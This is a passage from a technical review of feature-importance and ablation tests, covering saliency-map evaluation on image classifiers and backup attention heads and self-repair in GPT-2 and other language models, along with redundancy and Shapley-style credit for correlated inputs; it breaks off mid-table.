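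One suggested test is to keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the rest and retrain the network. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network trained on a random 10% of the pixels reached 78.6% accuracy. Training on the 10% that integrated gradients scored highest gave 99.0%, almost the same as with full images, but training on the 10% that scored lowest still gave 97.0%. Neither set is necessary for high accuracy, since a network can reach it with the other.

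### Class information in the mask

Some of that accuracy may come from the position of the missing pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already mentioned this problem, and Rong and colleagues worked out how large it can be. In their example, a classifier detects whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good saliency map highlights the object, so ROAR deletes the object and leaves a grey hole on the same side. The retrained classifier can use the hole to tell which side the object was on, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score even though it was correct.

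Let $M$ be the mask, which records which pixels are missing, $x'$ the altered image and $C$ the class. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one variable reveals about another. Rong and colleagues split what the altered image reveals about the class into three terms:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The first term is the information the remaining pixel values add once the mask is known, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask adds once the altered image is known. If every missing pixel has the same grey value, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

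Rong and colleagues tested how much the mask reveals by training a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for full images. High accuracy after retraining therefore doesn't prove that the remaining pixels could replace the missing ones.

Their solution, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the mask by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Where several adjacent pixels are missing, the method solves for all of them together. Like the ghost variables of Delicado and Peña, this restores much of the information in each missing pixel that other pixels also carry, and deletes the rest.

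With grey filling, removing the highest-scoring pixels first gave a ranking of eight saliency methods unrelated to the one from removing the lowest-scoring pixels first (rank correlation −0.01). The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. Retraining also now made little difference to the rankings, so Rong and colleagues dropped it, which cut the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. But ROAD still favours blurred maps. Blurring a map improved its score in 78 of the 81 comparisons by Song and colleagues.

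### Fine-tuning once with random masks

Two later tests avoid the leak by adapting the classifier to random masks, which reveal nothing about the class. A single adapted classifier can then be used to compare every saliency method, so less retraining is needed.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the classifier on images with random parts missing. It then deletes a random selection of the high-scoring pixels, never more than were missing during fine-tuning. To check this test, the paper adds increasing amounts of noise to saliency maps, so that the correct ranking is known in advance. On CIFAR-100, the test ranked the noisy versions of SmoothGrad-Squared perfectly, while ROAR's ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with the correct one. For Grad-CAM, which produces smooth, coarse maps, the correlation was 0.60 for F-Fidelity and −0.99 for ROAR, which put the noisiest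 maps first.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) describes a test that divides each image into 16 patches and fine-tunes a classifier on ImageNet with one random patch missing from half the images. The test deletes each patch in turn and compares the fall in the classifier's output with the patch's total saliency score. Fine-tuning takes about seven hours for a ResNet-50, the network that Hooker and colleagues used, and changes it only slightly. Confidence in the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and fine-tuned networks, compared with 0.133 between the original and a network of another design.

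Among 23 saliency methods, the best one that works with any classifier had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with the measured effects. The correlation was 0.80 for BagNet-33, a classifier designed to be easy to explain.

Deleting the most damaging patch in each image lowered the fine-tuned network's accuracy from 76.9% to 54.0%. That patch covers about 6% of the image, yet deleting it reduced accuracy more than removing a random 90% of the pixels and retraining did. The comparison is loose, because Hesse and colleagues picked the worst patch for each image and did not retrain from scratch. Still, the patch matters a lot even though each pixel in it is replaceable. Two patches can share information in the same way that pixels do.

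Neither test has replaced ROAR. Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider it computationally demanding but one of the more defensible tests, because it controls for unfamiliar images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it on CIFAR-10, where removing half the pixels, chosen by the paper's new method, cut accuracy after retraining to about 30%. The paper concludes that the method finds the features essential to the model's decisions, but accuracy after retraining cannot by itself show what the original model used.

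### What the original classifier needs

Cai and colleagues compared the information in an image with the information a given classifier can use. They kept only the 10% of pixels with the highest integrated gradients in CIFAR-10 images and varied how much the network could adapt. The original network was 94.4% accurate on full images.

| What could adapt | Accuracy with the top 10% of pixels | Accuracy with a random 10% |
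|---|---|---|
| Only the final layer | 31.6% | 19.1% |
| All layers, starting from the original network | 70.0% | 42.2% |
| A new network trained from scratch | 83.9% | 63.3% |

The same pixels look nearly sufficient for a new network but far from sufficient for the original one. Part of the difference comes from the amount of training data, since the first two rows used only 10% and 20% of the training images. But the original network clearly cannot make full use of these pixels with its existing internal features, even when its final layer is adapted. Adapting only that layer is about 100 times faster than full retraining, and Cai and colleagues prefer it because it stays closer to the classifier the map is supposed to explain.

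Their test can also show that a map is poor. On ImageNet, integrated gradients did no better than random choice for SwinT, a transformer-based classifier. Cai and colleagues suspect that this happens because opposing effects cancel out. For example, for the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives both inputs a score of zero, although changing either one alone changes the output.

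Another approach keeps the original classifier and makes the altered images realistic. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes replacing a region with the same region of a paired source image, and mentions filling it in with a generative model as the alternative. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input and compares the result with random deletion of the same number of elements. These are forms of conditional resampling, and they can show whether this classifier's output depends on a region without introducing grey patches into the image. But the result depends on what replaces the region, and Cai and colleagues object that a generative model gives the analyst less control over what has been removed. If the model replaces a dog's ear with another ear, the output may hardly change, even if the classifier relies on ears.

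## Attention heads in GPT-2: removed parts and their backups

An image classifier retrained on images with missing pixels can learn to manage without them. A language model can partly make up for a missing internal component even without retraining, because its later components take the output of earlier ones as input. The loss from an ablation, which removes a component or replaces its output, therefore depends on both that component and how the rest of the model responds.

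### Direct effects

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A head compares the current token's hidden state with those of the tokens up to that point and gives each token a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It uses these weights to average information from the tokens and turns the result into a vector, which the model adds to the current token's hidden state. Blocks of neurons called MLP layers also add vectors. The hidden state is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream.

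After the last layer, the model divides this sum by a scale $s$ that depends on its length, and multiplies the result by a fixed vector $w_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The product is the token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. If $c_i$ is the vector that component $i$ added, then apart from a constant

$$\text{logit}(t) = \frac{w_t \cdot \sum_i c_i}{s} = \sum_i \frac{w_t \cdot c_i}{s}$$

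Each term on the right is the direct effect of one internal component. It is a magnitude score because it gives the size of that component's contribution in the intact model.

The terms in the formula are not independent of each other, even though it resembles an additive model. Deleting a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 changes the input to the heads in layers 10 and 11, so their terms can change too, and so can $s$. In NAVAR, deleting one contribution leaves the others unchanged.

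### The name-mover heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small fills in a missing name. One of their sentences begins with Mary and John going to a store and stops after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They measured the margin, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

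They traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this information to steer a later group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then give most of their attention to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its output from that run. The margin fell most for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero). It rose for heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called these two heads negative name movers and speculated that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

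They then removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%. Other heads now had larger direct effects than before, and Wang and colleagues labelled the top eight as backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these eight behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two favoured the repeated name.

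Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuit of 26 heads was complete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared the remaining margins. When they searched for the sets of heads that made the two margins differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The circuit was therefore missing something that the model could use, even with the eight backups included.

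### Self-repair

Self-repair is the change in later components that partly restores the output after an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they removed whole attention layers by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. They expected removal to weaken the prediction by at least the layer's direct effect, because it should also disrupt whatever later layers compute from that output. For most prompts and layers, removal weakened the prediction by less than that.

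Part of the recovery came from a later attention layer, whose direct effect increased. In the examples, this happened in layer 20 after the removal of an earlier layer such as 18. The late MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked token, and they lowered it less when the layer promoting that token was missing. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

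Wang and colleagues guessed that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues say the Hydra study disproves this, because its model was trained without dropout. The study shows that self-repair can develop without dropout, but dropout could still have contributed in GPT-2.

A whole layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single heads from models of several families and tested them on ordinary text, including a million tokens for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They define self-repair as

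$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it did not fully make up for the loss. For the same head, it also varied greatly between tokens, from almost none to so much that the correct token scored higher without the head than with it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

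One mechanism involves no other head or neuron. Removing a head usually shortens the final sum, so the model divides by a smaller scale $s'$, which enlarges everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $s$ is 2% larger than $s'$. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

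Another mechanism is the MLP response from the Hydra study, which Rushing and Nanda traced to small sets of neurons. Suppose a head directly adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

The amount of repair also depends on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, also used the task with two names and removed heads that retrieve the right one. They chose the number of heads so that every model lost a direct effect of 0.5. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network made up the entire loss, and the margin ended 0.05 higher than before. In the model with 12 billion, 0.38 of the 0.5 was not recovered. Heads with equal direct effects can therefore look dispensable in a small model and important in a large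 one.

Gupta and colleagues divide the repair into weaker suppression of the right name, stronger support from other components, and rescaling. When they removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, these three effects contributed 0.32, 0.51 and about 0.14 to a total repair of 0.97. Suppression could weaken more in the smaller Pythia model, where the suppressing heads lowered the intact model's margin by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the largest model.

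### Removing the primaries and the backups together

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the three name movers and eight backups in GPT-2 small to develop a method for finding backups. On its prompts, the intact model's margin was 2.57. Setting the outputs of the three name movers (the "primaries") to zero lowered the margin by 0.28, to 2.29, though their combined direct effect was 2.52.

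| Heads | Direct effect in the intact model | Direct effect without the primaries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The eight backups account for only about half of the repair, although Gong and colleagues attribute the small loss to them. The backups' direct effect rose by 1.11, while that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16. The 1.16 probably includes a large change in the negative name movers, which have less to suppress once the primary name movers are removed.

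Removing heads separately and together gave very different results.

| Heads removed | Sum of losses from single removals | Loss from joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primaries | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the whole set does almost twice as much damage as we would expect from the single removals. Like the two thermometers, either group is nearly dispensable while the other remains. If we treat each group as a player and calculate Shapley values from these losses, the primaries get 0.64 and the backups 0.66, even though their direct effects in the intact model differ by more than a factor of four.

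Even the joint loss understates what these heads contribute. Their direct effects add up to 3.09, so if removing all eleven causes a loss of 1.30, the rest of the model must still be restoring more than half of that total.

### Scoring a head by the growth in its effect

The method, conditional co-ablation, starts with a primary set $S$ that the analyst supplies. It measures what happens when a further head $u$ is removed, with the primaries in place and then without them. Let $z$ be the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary, with a subscript for the heads removed:

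$$\delta_u = z_{\text{intact}} - z_{u}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_{S} - z_{S \cup u}$$

The score is the growth in the size of this effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(\delta_{u|S}) - E(\delta_u)$$

$E$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Raising every logit equally gives zero variance, which is appropriate because the probabilities don't change. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers. With three primaries, scoring the other 141 heads takes 283 runs over the prompts, in addition to the intact run.

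A head scores zero if removing it has the same effect in both conditions, whether that effect is large or absent. A backup head scores high because removing it starts to matter when the primary heads are gone.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual heads in the intact model can fail to tell a backup from an irrelevant head. Their example has a backup with activity $a_b$ and an irrelevant head with activity $a_n$, both equal to 1. The logits are

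$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

where $w$ is the change that favours the right answer, and $q$ is 1 when the primaries are present and 0 when they are not. While $q$ is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Removing the backup changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is zero. The same holds for the irrelevant head, since $a_n$ does not appear in the formula. The two heads have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect, so any score computed from these must give them the same value. After the primaries are removed, $q$ is 0 and the bracket equals $a_b$. Removing the backup now deletes $w$, while removing the other head still does nothing.

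This is a worst case, because the real backups have some effect in the intact model. The proof also does not cover scores that compare heads with each other, such as whether two heads tend to be active on the same prompts.

### How well the method finds the backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads by several scores and calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for each. Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not a backup.

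| Score | Model in which it is measured | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP*, a corrected gradient score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Activity correlated with that of the primaries | Intact | 0.93 |
| Effect of removing the head | Without the primaries | 0.758 |
| Growth in AtP* | Both | 0.938 |
| Growth in the effect of removal (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |

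AtP* was the best of the intact-model scores that treat each head separately. Its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.938 when Gong and colleagues took the difference between the two conditions, so comparing them matters far more than exactly how the effect is measured. The correlation score did almost as well and doesn't require removing anything, which fits the limit of the proof, but it can only show that heads are active together, not that one takes over from another.

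Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight labelled backups are among the eight top-ranked heads. Some of the other four top-ranked heads may be backups that were not labelled, because Wang and colleagues labelled only the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the removal. To avoid depending on that choice, Gong and colleagues built a second reference set of five heads using only measurements of the intact model. Their method reached an AUC of 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single removal.

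To test whether general disruption could also produce a high score, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the primaries in depth, damage to the margin and size of the change to the output. Using the 16 closest matches as the primary set gave an average AUC of only 0.40. Rescaling did not explain the result either, since the AUC rose to 0.983 when they kept the scale at its intact values.

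They also checked that the selected heads take part in the repair. After removing the primaries, they held the top eight heads at their intact outputs so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight labelled backups instead and 0.27 when they held random heads. The labelled backups' direct effect had risen by 1.11, but blocking that rise lowered the margin by only about half as much, presumably because other components compensated again.

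Gong and colleagues last tested whether the circuit was complete. They measured how much the margin fell when they removed the primaries from the full model, and again when they removed them from a circuit with all heads outside it replaced by averages. The difference between the two falls is the circuit's incompleteness. It was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups, 0.24 after adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation, and 0.50 after adding random heads instead.

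Low incompleteness does not show that the method found the right heads. The circuit with the labelled backups scored 0.30, worse than the one with the method's own selection. The lowest incompleteness, 0.18, came from eight heads with large effects in the model without the primaries, and only one of them was a labelled backup. Gong and colleagues therefore compared removing each selection with removing the labelled backups. The margins differed by an average of 0.99 for conditional co-ablation, 1.24 for random heads and 1.71 for the selection with the lowest incompleteness. This favours their method, but a difference of 0.99 is not a close match when the intact margin is 2.57.

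Evidence from beyond this circuit is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the score agreed with the repair measured for each head, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the main induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, along with ten heads chosen by each method. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation always did more damage than removing random ones. Averaged over model families, it did 6.70 times as much damage, but removing those chosen by AtP*, which uses only the intact model, did 6.86 times as much.

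### Whether the backups were dormant

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later components oppose the signal from earlier ones all the time, and that an ablation releases this opposition. On this account, nothing switches on after a failure, although the word "backup" suggests that something does.

Complete removal can't distinguish the two accounts, because it shows only the two ends of the process. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 by degrees. They ran the same sentence with the two names exchanged and moved the heads' outputs from their original values towards those from the second run. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 for the original signal, 0 for the midpoint, which favours neither name, and −1 for the exchanged signal. For each later head, they measured its contribution $E$ to the margin at each dose. A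 switch would give a flat line followed by a rise, but most heads followed

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

Of the circuit's ten heads in later layers, seven fitted this straight line, all with a negative slope $\gamma$, so their contributions grew steadily as the original signal weakened. The negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.89, followed by a backup at −0.13. Two other backups hardly responded. The second negative name mover followed a curve, which became a straight line when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7. In four larger models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 smaller components also had slopes clearly different from zero.

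A steady response also appears in the data from Gong and colleagues. As they weakened the three primaries in four equal steps, the average loss from removing a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

These results are good evidence against a sudden switch, but a straight line does not show that a backup opposed the right name in the intact model. A head with $E = 0.1 - 0.1\lambda$ contributes nothing in the intact model, where $\lambda = 1$, and 0.1 when the name movers favour neither name, where $\lambda = 0$. We could describe it as a dormant backup that gradually becomes active or as a constant contribution of 0.1 that the name movers' signal cancels, and both descriptions give the same predictions. The second description fits head 10.7 more literally, because that head lowers the right name's score in the intact model.

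Some backups may be dormant only on this task. Rushing and Nanda found that these heads also move names in ordinary text. When given the hidden state that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to move names in the task's sentences too. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the first head able to do a job does it and adds a signal that the job is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. Their evidence is preliminary, and they report that some other kinds of heads do not seem to have such replacements.

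### Gradients and joint removal in small transformers

Redundant parts can also all be in use in the intact model. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) studied this in very small transformers with four layers and 20 components (16 heads and four MLP layers). The models learned to reverse or sort short lists of numbers and were tested on longer ones.

Ye ranked the components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and compared this ranking with the fall in accuracy after replacing each component's output with its mean. On the reversal task, the rank correlation averaged 0.72 over nine training runs. On the sorting task, it averaged 0.27 over ten runs and ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

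Ye then examined the components that ranked much higher by gradient than by ablation. On sorting, removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. The small average drop is partly a result of the selection, since a component had to rank low by ablation to be in this group, but the selection does not explain the large joint drop. The large gradients had pointed to components that mattered as a group, which removing them one at a time did not show.

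Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average loss per component instead of the sum. Ye's counts average about 3.5 such heads per run. If the joint removal covered that many components, their single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be roughly four times that sum.

The runs also differed widely. In one, removing components one at a time raised accuracy by half a point on average, while removing them together lowered it by 73 points, to zero. In another, removing one component lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing them all lowered it by 14, less than twice as much. Redundancy was therefore common in these models but not universal, and two toy tasks provide little evidence about large language models.

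### Why single removals understate both kinds of redundancy

Suppose a model relies on heads A and B to choose "Mary" over "John", and the rest of the model puts "John" ahead by 1. If the redundancy is in use, both heads are active and each adds 2 to the margin for "Mary". If B is a dormant backup, A adds 4 and B adds nothing unless A is missing, in which case B adds 4.

| | Both heads in use | B is a dormant backup |
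|---|---|---|
| Direct effects of A and B | 2 and 2 | 4 and 0 |
| Margin in the intact model | 3 | 3 |
| Margin without A | 1 | 3 |
| Margin without B | 1 | 3 |
| Margin without both | −1 | −1 |

The model answers correctly whenever the margin is positive. In both versions, removing either head alone leaves every answer right, and removing both makes every answer wrong. An analyst who measures accuracy after single removals would therefore give all four heads an importance of zero. When both heads are in use, the remaining head already contributes enough to keep the margin positive. When B is dormant, removing it changes no answers because A is still there, and removing A changes none because B takes over.

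Measuring the margin distinguishes the two cases. When both heads are in use, removing either one lowers the margin by 2 and removing both lowers it by 4, so the losses add up. Ye's large joint losses in accuracy could arise in this way, without any component changing to compensate. Gong and colleagues give better evidence of compensation because they measured the margin and found a joint loss almost twice the sum of the single losses. But the margin doesn't always reveal redundancy between heads that are both in use. If a later component needs a signal from only one of them, as in an OR gate, removing either head alone leaves the margin unchanged.

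Removing heads together exposes both kinds, as it does for groups of tabular inputs, but the analyst has to know which heads to remove. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Conditional co-ablation avoids searching these combinations only if the primary heads are already known, and Gong and colleagues leave finding them as a separate problem.

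## What the cases share, where they differ, and which test answers which question

In every case so far, the size of a contribution did not show what would happen without it. The tests used to find this out differed in what they removed and in whether anything else could replace it.

| Case | Object of the score | Possible replacement | Removal | Can the rest adapt? | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
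| Two correlated inputs | One term of a linear model | The other input | Refitting without it | Yes, through refitting | A forecaster can drop either input cheaply, but not both |
| Persistent series | The latest value | Older lags or a second indicator | Refitting without it | Yes, through refitting | The cost of losing the latest value, given what remains |
| Random forest | One input | Correlated inputs | Shuffling | No | This forest uses the input, or errs on unrealistic cases |
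| Democracy indicators | One indicator's contribution | Related indicators and the target's own past | Zeroing the contribution | No | This model forecasts better or worse without that term |
| Rare sensor | An infrequent, large contribution | A second sensor | Deleting the contribution | No | The average loss, if the test set has enough events |
| Massive activations | Four huge internal values | A constant | Zeroing or averaging | Later layers respond | The model needs the constant, not its variation |
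| Attention heads | Direct effect on a logit | Backup heads | Zeroing or averaging | Yes, within the same run | What this network loses after later parts respond |
| Image pixels | Gradient at each pixel | Neighbouring pixels | Greying out and retraining | Yes, through retraining | A new classifier can or cannot manage without them |

### What a small loss means

These tests disagree mostly because they differ in whether the rest of the model can adapt. In NAVAR or a random forest, everything else stays fixed. In GPT-2, later heads respond within the same run, while a refitted regression or a retrained classifier can change completely.

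In a fixed additive model, a small loss in performance after removing a contribution therefore suggests that the contribution was small or unhelpful. In GPT-2, it may instead mean that a backup head compensated. The loss must stay small after retraining to suggest that other inputs supply the information.

Setting an input's contribution to zero in a fixed model leaves a formula that uses only the other inputs. A model refitted without that input could in principle learn the same formula, so apart from training error, its loss is never higher. A small increase in loss after deletion is therefore good evidence that the analyst can drop the input, but a large increase is only weak evidence that a refitted model would need it.

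In the suffrage example, equal protection passed the forecast-necessity test, but deleting its contribution raised the loss by only about 0.003%. If that figure holds in general, refitting without equal protection should raise this forecaster's loss by no more than that amount, which would mean the forecaster hardly needs the indicator despite the test result. A better model of suffrage might use the indicator more, and its loss might then rise more without it.

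### The case for magnitude scores

A model in use is not refitted when an input fails. If thermometer A starts to read 5 °C too high, the heater forecast falls by 1.5 kWh, while the same fault in B lowers it by 0.1 kWh. B still shows the right temperature when A fails, but the model gives B too little weight to correct the error. The coefficients, 0.30 and 0.02, show that a fault in A is 15 times as harmful as the same fault in B. The refitting loss does not show this difference because it is zero for both thermometers.

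The same reasoning shows which instrument has to be more accurate. In a correct linear model, random measurement error with variance $s^2$ in an input with coefficient $\beta$ adds $\beta^2 s^2$ to the expected squared error. An error with a standard deviation of 1 °C adds 0.09 for A and 0.0004 for B, so A's instrument has to be more accurate. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) lists deciding which inputs to measure accurately among the main uses of fixed-model scores, along with working out which situations could make a model fail.

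Manipulation also depends on the model actually in use. Someone who wanted to lower the forecast would warm A, even if a model trained without A could have predicted just as well. Similarly, a person refused a loan has a complaint about the model the lender used, whatever other models it could have trained.

Magnitude scores also have practical advantages. They take little compute and don't use outcomes, so an analyst can track them before the outcomes are known. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) adds that they can be used to diagnose proxy behaviour, where a model relies on one input as a stand-in for another. A test that counts shared information as redundant could miss this.

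These are good reasons, and refitting is the wrong test for such questions. But the analyst must still choose a magnitude score that fits the possible fault. Suppose the heater model also used a pressure gauge with a coefficient of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its contribution would have a variance of 0.16, well below A's 0.45, yet an error of one unit in the gauge reading would move the forecast by 4 kWh. The coefficient or the response curve is a better guide here, because the variance of a contribution reflects the input's usual range, and a broken or manipulated input may leave that range.

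### Two duplicates that both score zero

Relying on necessity alone leads to the opposite mistake. An analyst who drops every input with a refitting loss of zero would drop both of the duplicate thermometers, and the forecast would lose everything they contributed.

Near-copies cause the same problem in practice. Raskutti and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends on three pairs of almost identical inputs, and added twelve noise inputs. Refitting gave the six useful inputs such low importance scores that the noise inputs had similar scores from estimation error alone. Someone looking only at these scores could conclude that nothing in the data predicts the outcome.

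Raskutti and colleagues found an even more extreme result in real data from 461 breast tumours, using 300 molecular measurements to distinguish two types of cancer. One of their twelve scoring methods, MinShap, scores each input by the smallest gain it brings when added to any set of the others. All 300 measurements scored zero, yet a random forest trained on them distinguished the tumour types on held-out samples with an area under the ROC curve of 0.770.

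They attribute the zeros to correlation, since a typical measurement had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match. Correlation is probably only part of the reason, because a correlation of 0.72 leaves about half the variance unshared, and their simulations show that taking the smallest of many noisy estimates also pushes MinShap towards zero.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues nevertheless defend the principle that an input with no exclusive information should score zero. In their example of a house-price model, the number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information, while the neighbourhood adds something new, so a measure of unique contributions should give less credit to the rooms and the area. They accept that this is undesirable if the goal is to find every useful predictor.

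A simple partial remedy for the duplicate problem is to drop one input, refit, and test the rest again. Once thermometer A is gone, B becomes necessary and stays in. To study an input in more detail, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with a group that contains only that input, repeatedly adding the remaining input most correlated with the group, and measuring the refitting loss for the whole group each time. In the two-input example, the loss would jump from 0.0975 to 3.9 at the second step. A jump like this shows that the added input had been making up for the loss of the original when only the original was dropped.

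### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value divides the joint value of duplicate inputs between them, so they don't both score zero. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend it when several correlated measurements record the same underlying thing and the analyst has to allocate credit among them.

Verdinelli and Wasserman object that if an outcome depends on an input with variance 1 and coefficient $\beta$, and the data contain $d$ identical copies of that input, each copy gets a score of only $\beta^2/d$. With 100 copies, each gets 1% of the importance and looks negligible, as it does under refitting. Adding the 100 scores recovers the full value, but the analyst has to know which inputs belong together.

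They also question the averaging. Most subsets of the inputs make poor models that nobody would use, so it is unclear why an input's performance in them should count. A Shapley value of 7.2 also lacks the direct meaning of a refitting loss of 7.2, which is the rise in error from dropping the input. Estimating a Shapley value accurately can take thousands of refits.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues object more to crediting unused inputs. In their simulation, an unused input received a clearly positive score because it had a correlation of 0.6 with the useful one.

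Whether this is a mistake depends on what the score is for. The unused input would be quite useful if the other became unavailable, and the Shapley value reflects that. But an analyst who already has both inputs cannot use that value to decide which one to keep paying for.

### Taking the correlation out

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose that an input's importance should be zero exactly when the regression function does not change with that input, whatever its correlations with other inputs. Their decorrelated loss meets this condition but is hard to estimate, as the two-input example showed.

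In the later of their two papers, they recommend a compromise that is easier to estimate:

$$\text{normalised loss}_j = \frac{\text{refitting loss}_j}{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid X_{-j}])^2\big]}$$

The denominator is the part of the input's variance that the other inputs can't predict. For $X_1$ in the two-input example, the result is $0.0975/0.0975 = 1$, which is the squared coefficient. In nonlinear models, correlation still has some effect. Dividing by 0.0975 also multiplies any error in the estimated loss by about ten, so the correction is least reliable where the inputs overlap most. For exact copies, the correction gives 0/0. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider that reasonable, because no one can then tell from the data how much the outcome depends on each copy.

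Verdinelli and Wasserman had earlier suggested a cruder approach, which discards every other input whose correlation with the one of interest exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, before measuring the refitting loss. This gives 3.80 for $X_1$, because $X_2$ is no longer there to replace it. The result is easy to interpret as the value of $X_1$ when no close substitute is available.

Du and colleagues defend nearly the opposite position, that correlated inputs may each deserve credit. In genetics, for example, the activity of many genes rises and falls together because they belong to the same biological pathway. A biologist may want to know which genes carry the signal, including those that add nothing beyond the rest. Similarly, a language model can still respond to a word that the context makes predictable.

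Their method transforms the inputs into independent hidden variables, measures the importance of each hidden variable, and passes that importance back to the original inputs. For a linear model with standardised normal inputs, the importance of input $l$ is

$$v_l = \sum_j S_{lj}^2\,(S\beta)_j^2$$

where $\beta$ contains the coefficients and $S$ is the symmetric square root of the correlation matrix. At a correlation of 0.95, $S$ has 0.81 on the diagonal and 0.59 elsewhere. If the outcome is $X_1$ alone, the two hidden variables account for 66% and 34% of its variance. $X_2$ gets 34% of the importance of the first and 66% of the second, which adds up to 0.45.

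This equals the Shapley value of $X_2$. The two methods always agree in a linear model with two normal inputs of equal variance. The table gives the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ under each measure for three versions of the example.

| Measure | Outcome $X_1 + X_2$, ρ = 0.95 | Outcome $X_1$, ρ = 0.95 | Outcome $X_1 + X_2$, exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
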